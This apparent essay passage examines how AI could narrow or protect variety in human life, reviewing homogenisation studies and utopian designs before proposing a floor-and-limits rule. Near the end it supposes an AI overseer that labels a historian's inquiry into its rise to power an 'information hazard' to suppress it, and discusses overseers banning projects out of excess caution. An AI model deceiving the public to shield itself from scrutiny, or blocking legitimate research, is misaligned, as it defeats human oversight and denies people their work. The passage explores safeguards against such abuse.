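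Giving curiosity a small weight would not make an AI safe. Suppose an AI tries to maximize well-being plus one-tenth of the information it gains. An experiment that lowers people's well-being by 1,000 units is then worth doing if it yields more than 10,000 units of information, and a superintelligence might find many such experiments. People's safety should therefore limit what the AI may do to find things out. The limits could include a minimum level of well-being for each person and a rule against studying people in harmful ways without their consent. Medical researchers still make discoveries under similar rules.

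These limits would protect people from harm caused by the AI's curiosity, but they wouldn't help people satisfy their own. An AI could treat everyone well and still make every discovery itself, including the proofs the mathematicians had hoped to find. If its makers want people to keep making discoveries, they have to give the AI that goal too.

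## How AI could narrow or protect variety in human life

Today's AI systems can affect how varied people's lives are, whatever values their makers give them. Millions of people ask a handful of chatbots for stories, recipes, essay topics and research ideas. If the chatbots suggest similar things to everyone, people's work could become more alike, even though each person is glad of the help.

### How similar chatbots' answers are

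In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They collected 50 answers to each request from each model. To compare two answers, they turned each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated a similarity score, which is near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the largest group of answers compared time to a river and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

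These scores mean little unless we know how similar two good but different answers would be. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different requests usually score between 0.1 and 0.2. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. For example, one metaphor might compare time to a river and another to a thief. Pairs with different ideas, like these, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. The models do seem to repeat ideas, but less than the comparison with answers to different requests suggests.

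Nobody has measured how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. The river is one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might overuse it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that most came from language models.

They also found that rewording a request can help. When they asked for unusual metaphors, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of different ideas did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

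### Writing with AI help

In the best-known early experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported in 2024 that ideas from a language model made individual writers' stories more creative but also more like each other. But people can ignore or change what a chatbot suggests, so similar suggestions need not lead to similar work.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked 644 people to write metaphors for experiences such as their most boring class. Some people worked alone. Others received five AI-written metaphors, which they could use, change or ignore. A third group wrote their own metaphors and received AI help only with explaining them. The table shows how close the metaphors were, on average, to the centre of their group. Higher numbers mean more similar metaphors.

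| Writers | No AI | AI suggested metaphors | AI helped explain the writer's own metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native English speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

When they worked alone, non-native speakers wrote more varied metaphors than native speakers. AI-suggested ideas made the metaphors more alike within each group, and the difference between the groups was no longer detectable. When AI helped with explanations, the metaphors stayed about as varied as before, but the explanations became more similar in style.

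Writers still had a reason to accept the suggestions, because independent raters who did not know which writers had used AI found the metaphors written with AI suggestions more apt and better explained. Among metaphors by native speakers, the raters also found those written with AI suggestions more novel and surprising. Each writer could therefore gain a little while the collection became less varied. This loss of variety could eventually make people's lives worse, for instance if readers got bored or groups ran short of new ideas. Anyone who values variety for its own sake would regret the loss even if it made no one's life worse.

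*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 247 people each wrote two short essays. The ideas in essays written alone had an average similarity of 0.735, compared with 0.748 in essays written with one chatbot, a small but statistically significant increase. With two chatbots that had different roles, such as raising counterarguments and checking evidence, the average was 0.737. This suggests that the way chatbots are set up affects how similar people's ideas become, although the difference between one chatbot and two was not quite significant. People with two chatbots were also more likely to feel overwhelmed.

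Estimates of AI's effect on the variety of ideas differ a lot. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) combines earlier experiments and finds that working with AI reduced variety by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. But that average comes from only six measurements of 1,017 people in total. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI a range of characters can reduce the loss, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive.

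### The range of topics in science

AI could narrow science by drawing researchers towards the questions it is good at answering. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025 and identified about 311,000 that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But samples of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI study also cited each other 22% less than papers that built on the same non-AI study.

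Hao and colleagues think AI narrows research mainly because it works best on subjects with plenty of data. Researchers who use it gather around those subjects, and questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, may get less attention.

AI papers made up only 0.75% of the total, so the 4.63% figure does not mean that science as a whole has narrowed by that much. Most of the evidence also comes from the decades before modern chatbots, and Hao and colleagues say that they cannot fully establish what AI caused.

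Two studies that focus on the years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 give a different picture. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The variety of topics stayed almost constant in mathematics and physics. Computer science had been narrowing since well before 2022, as computer scientists converged on subjects such as deep learning. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of that change disappeared when the researchers removed standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions.

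*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields, and found that they were exploring more. The average number of fields in which a scientist published rose from 2.3 in 2022 to 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. In 2025, 35.5% of them published in a field new to them, compared with 30.4% in 2022. AI may have made unfamiliar subjects easier to enter, but this study can't show that it did. Scientists whose papers showed more signs of AI writing were already working in more fields before 2023, although the gap then widened.

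Individual scientists can broaden their work while their field narrows. If ten biologists who each studied a different beetle species all switch to the same three species, each biologist studies three species instead of one, but the group covers only three instead of ten. This does not seem to have happened in Zheng and colleagues' data, because papers in the major fields also became more evenly spread across topics.

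### Why these results do not settle the long run

The writing experiments lasted only minutes, so they don't show what happens to somebody who writes with AI for twenty years. She might stop looking for her own ideas, or she might get tired of the usual suggestions and learn to avoid them. Some convergence reverses, though fashionable ideas are harder to drop than fashionable words. Bekkerman and colleagues report that the word "delve", which chatbots overused, was rare in scientific papers before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025. They attribute the fall to changes in the models and to people noticing the habit.

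AI may also do a much larger share of the work. According to *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), most experiments have left a person in charge and used AI as a helper. Variety may suffer more when AI systems produce the ideas themselves. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 research ideas with AI systems and found them more concentrated than human papers in the same areas. The ideas also stayed closer to the literature they started from than later human research did. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a similar result for 2,200 college admissions essays, in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay. But developers can change their models, and a civilisation that wanted variety could pay them to do so.

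Variety across a society also differs from variety within a life. If a hundred towns each have their own cuisine, and every town then opens restaurants serving all hundred, the towns become more alike, but the people in each can eat a hundred kinds of food instead of one. AI might have a similar effect by translating every book and teaching every craft to anyone who asks. Most of these studies compare different people's work, so they can't show whether any one life is becoming more or less interesting.

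### Four designs for a society

These effects are mostly unplanned, but once AI systems run much of a society, people could decide deliberately how much comfort, risk and variety it should contain. Novelists and philosophers have proposed several arrangements, which differ in who makes that decision and what happens to those who disagree.

| Design | Who sets the balance | Who may leave | What is forbidden |
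|---|---|---|---|
| *Brave New World* | Ten World Controllers | Only those a Controller sends away | Science and art that might unsettle people |
| Banks's Culture | Each person, within a society run by machines | Anyone | Mainly harming others |
| Nozick's framework | Each community, for its own members | Anyone | Attacking other communities or trapping members |
| Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* | Not specified | Not specified | Superior minds taking over people's lives |

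Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe in Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel *Brave New World*, was once a gifted physicist. He gave up research to help run a society that keeps people content by conditioning them from birth and supplying a drug called soma. Mond forbids the publication of a biologist's ingenious new theory because he fears readers might decide that the purpose of life is to enlarge knowledge rather than to maintain well-being. He privately admits that this may be true.

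A hedonist may find it hard to object to Mond's policy, since most of his subjects are happy. But Mond could be wrong about what makes them happiest, and nobody can find out if he suppresses the research that would show it. A civilisation that relied on AI could suppress such research less visibly. If everyone used the same AI assistant to find papers, the assistant could leave out the biologist's theory.

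Mond sends misfits to islands, where he says they will meet the most interesting people in the world. Exile is better than prison, but it doesn't give people the right to leave the society when they choose. When John, who grew up outside this society, asks to go to an island too, Mond refuses because he wants to continue experimenting with him. Pala, the island in a later Huxley novel, has no such controller.

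The Culture is a galactic civilisation in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. Superintelligent machines called Minds run its ships and habitats, and nobody has to work. People who want danger can choose it. In *Look to Windward*, some people raft on lava, and a few do so without a backup copy of their minds, so a fatal accident would be final. The Culture has hardly any laws, but a drone may follow a murderer everywhere to stop him killing again. People can also leave, and a whole faction does when the Culture goes to war.

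The Culture comes closer than Mond's society to offering both safety and adventure, but it depends on the Minds' good intentions. In *The Player of Games*, the master player Gurgeh is bored because he has beaten nearly everyone. A drone blackmails him into travelling to a distant empire, where he plays the greatest game of his life. He later learns that the Culture's agents had manipulated him from the start. The trip cures his boredom, but he never gave informed consent to its danger or purpose.

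Yudkowsky has criticised the Culture because its human characters matter so little beside the Minds. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his checklist for imagining a better future, he advises people to picture an ordinary day for someone who has lived in utopia for a while, not the moment she first hears the good news. A tired peasant may be delighted to learn that he will never have to work again, but be bored two months later. Yudkowsky would therefore replace drudgery with better challenges instead of abolishing effort, and he doesn't want vastly superior minds to take over people's lives.

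That restraint can do harm. A superior mind might recognise that a tumour is causing a child's headache, and it would be cruel to keep quiet so that a human doctor could have the challenge of finding it. Yudkowsky has suggested elsewhere that an AI could improve the general conditions of life and let people manage within them, instead of intervening in every case. A city, for example, might make all its cliffs less deadly without telling anyone where to climb. But general improvements will miss some emergencies, and then somebody has to decide whether the AI should step in.

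Robert Nozick, who devised the experience machine, proposed a framework for utopia in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He doubted that one kind of community could suit everyone, and asked readers to imagine the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, the actress Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra living in the same one. His framework would let people form many communities, each with its own rules. A community could ban novels or require everyone to climb mountains, as long as people joined voluntarily and could leave.

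Nozick's framework lets people who prefer comfort and people who prefer adventure live in different communities without agreeing on how much interestingness matters. It also lets them learn from each other's experiments. But the right to leave does little for someone who has no money, speaks only a local language or can't find a community that will accept her. Nozick opposed taxing people to provide for others, so his framework does not guarantee her any help. The communities might also become alike, particularly if their founders all relied on the same AI system for advice on how to run them.

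### A combined rule

A society could combine parts of these designs in one rule with three requirements:

- **A floor:** everyone is entitled to a minimum level of well-being, and nobody may force another person below it.
- **Personal freedom:** adults may accept risks to themselves, including large ones.
- **Common limits:** nobody may pursue something that seriously endangers everyone, wherever they live.

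The rule lets people choose their own balance between comfort and interest as long as they respect the floor and the common limits.

| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| A woman wants to explore a flooded cave alone | Allowed, and rescuers come if she calls |
| Fifty adults found a village without modern medicine | Allowed, but anyone who changes her mind can get treatment |
| A ruler wants to keep slaves to make his kingdom more dramatic | Forbidden by the floor |
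| A laboratory wants to build a mirror bacterium | Forbidden by the common limits unless strong evidence shows it is safe |

A man who makes explosives in a block of flats is harder to classify, because he endangers himself and his neighbours, but not everyone. The simplest answer is to require the neighbours' consent, or to offer him a workshop where an explosion would harm only him.

The common limits have to apply in every community, because a disaster would spread across borders and small risks taken by many communities would add up. People who lose a project to these limits may deserve compensation. Nozick argued that if a state forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, for the safety of others, it should compensate that person for the disadvantage. On the same principle, scientists who have to give up a dangerous experiment might receive money and equipment for a safer one.

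The floor should be an offer of help that a competent adult can refuse. A hermit may choose to live on roots in a cave, but he should not be able to sign a contract that prevents anyone from feeding him later, because he might change his mind when he is starving.

This rule does not guarantee an interesting world, because it would let nearly everyone choose a life like the Pod. Someone who values variety for its own sake could open theatres, fund observatories and invite people out of their pods, but she couldn't force them to leave. She may think this gives her too little. The alternative would be to make some people live in ways they don't want so that the world is more varied.

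### Children born into a risky community

Suppose some adults settle on a remote mountain without rescue machines and accept a 1% chance of dying each year. A child born there who faced the same risk would have about a one-in-six chance of dying before she turned 18. She didn't accept that risk, so her parents' freedom to risk their own lives can't justify exposing her to it.

One solution is to let adults live on the mountain but forbid them to raise children there. That protects children, but the community can then last only as long as it attracts newcomers. A milder rule would require the settlers to keep their children about as safe as children elsewhere, perhaps with rescue machines that respond only to children. The adults might complain that this spoils the character of the place, but their objection would be hard to justify to an injured child whom a rescue machine could have saved.

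Parents everywhere expose their children to some risk, for instance by taking them sailing, and forbidding all such risks would make childhood very dull. A society could instead limit the total danger and let parents choose which risks to allow within that limit.

Children also need a real chance to leave when they grow up. Nozick recognised that somebody must make sure they know about other ways of life, even if their parents would rather they didn't. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas partly dissented, arguing that the court should also consider what the children wanted. A child who might later leave the mountain needs an education that is useful elsewhere, visits to other places, and enough money and a place to live when she moves.

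The drawback is that many children may leave once they know what else there is, and some communities will disappear. The same requirement should apply to comfortable communities, because a girl who grows up in constant bliss but never learns to read has also lost many choices.

### People who cannot judge a risk

Some adults can't understand a danger well enough to accept it. A man with dementia may want to walk in the woods but forget that he could get lost. Forbidding the walk would keep him safe but take away one of his few remaining pleasures. Someone who knows him could go with him or let him walk with a tracking device. The floor justifies preventing severe harm, but not removing every risk from his life.

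Advanced technology could offer everyone changes to themselves whose effects they can't judge. Suppose a company offers to alter a woman's brain so that she finds mathematics as absorbing as music. She may understand the promised benefit but have no way to judge how else the change could affect her. Yudkowsky warns in his laws that temptations like this may be too powerful for the people offered them to handle.

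A society could require a waiting period, advice from somebody the company does not pay, and a reversible trial whenever one is possible. The woman might try the change for a month and then return to her old state before deciding. If nobody yet knows whether the change is reversible, a few well-informed volunteers could try it first, as in medical research.

A reasonable standard for consent would be that a person understands what could happen, roughly how likely it is and whether she could undo it. A climber can meet this standard without knowing how to calculate the strength of her rope. If people had to judge risks as well as the best AI, no human would ever be allowed to choose anything. Some people who meet the lower standard will still make choices they regret, and a society that allows personal risk has to accept that.

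### When an overseer uses safety as a pretext

Some person or AI system has to decide which pursuits endanger everyone, and could abuse that power. Suppose an AI system that oversees research learns that a historian is investigating how it came to power. It could announce that her work contains an information hazard and refuse to say more. The public couldn't easily tell this from a genuine warning about a deadly virus.

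The common limits should be narrow, covering physical catastrophes but not discoveries that make people discontented, so that Mond could not use them against the biologist's theory. An overseer should have to explain how the thing it wants to forbid could cause a catastrophe and why a smaller restriction would not be enough. Each ban could expire after a few years unless the overseer makes the case again. A separate court could hear appeals, and the overseer should have no power over who sits on it.

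Secrecy makes this harder because publicly explaining how to make a deadly virus would be dangerous. The court could examine such evidence in private, with experts whom the historian or scientist helps choose. This only partly solves the problem, since the experts might leak the information or be friends of the overseer.

If the evidence is too complex for people to understand, they may need other AI systems to check it. Those systems should come from different developers, because copies of the overseer would probably repeat its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues' results raise the worry that even different models may share blind spots, although models' use of similar metaphors about time is only weak evidence that they would make similar errors about viruses.

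Even an honest overseer may be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster it allowed but will rarely notice a discovery it prevented. It could publish how many projects it stops each year, and outside reviewers could re-examine a random sample of them. Even so, stricter checks on the overseer will sometimes delay an urgently needed ban. One compromise would be to let it ban a project immediately, with the ban lapsing after thirty days unless the court extended it.

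### Keeping early choices reversible

People may change their minds about how much interest and comfort matter once they have more experience of a safe, rich society. If their early choices are reversible, they can correct any mistakes. Suppose a society is 60% confident that it should make life calmer and 40% that it should make life more adventurous. The right choice would be worth 100 and the wrong one 40. If it commits permanently to calm, the expected value is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76.

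Now suppose it keeps both options open for a century, and what it learns gives it a 90% chance of choosing correctly. The expected value rises to 94, before subtracting any value lost by waiting. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if that loss is less than 18. But if a century of experience would raise the chance of choosing correctly only to 65%, the expected value would be 79, and waiting would be worthwhile only if the loss were less than 3.

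Some changes are physically reversible but unlikely to be reversed. People who have had their capacity for boredom removed may never ask for it back, since nothing bores them. A society could restore that capacity for a while and ask them again, or make sure that some people never have the treatment and can report what the others are missing. Schaeffer and colleagues' failed attempt to collect human answers suggests the smaller precaution of preserving large archives of writing from before chatbots, because it may soon be hard to find out how people write without them.

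Keeping choices reversible can require large sacrifices. A cautious society might delay a treatment that ends severe depression, and millions of people would suffer while it waited for more evidence. It would also have to maintain farms, skills and institutions that hardly anybody used, in case later generations wanted them. And if one group waits while another quickly claims most of the available resources, the group that waited may lose its options anyway.

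Many good things can't be reversed. Parents can't undo having a child, and a promise means little if either person can cancel it at any time. Nobody should want to bring back smallpox just to keep the option open. The case for reversibility is strongest for decisions that would bind everyone for a very long time, such as changing human nature or giving one AI system permanent control.

A society might also want to make some protections hard to undo. If a bare majority could abolish the floor or the right to leave, a temporary panic could trap people for generations. But the founders might set the floor at the wrong level, so later generations need a way to correct it. They could change the level by winning two votes held ten years apart, while the ban on slavery remained permanent.
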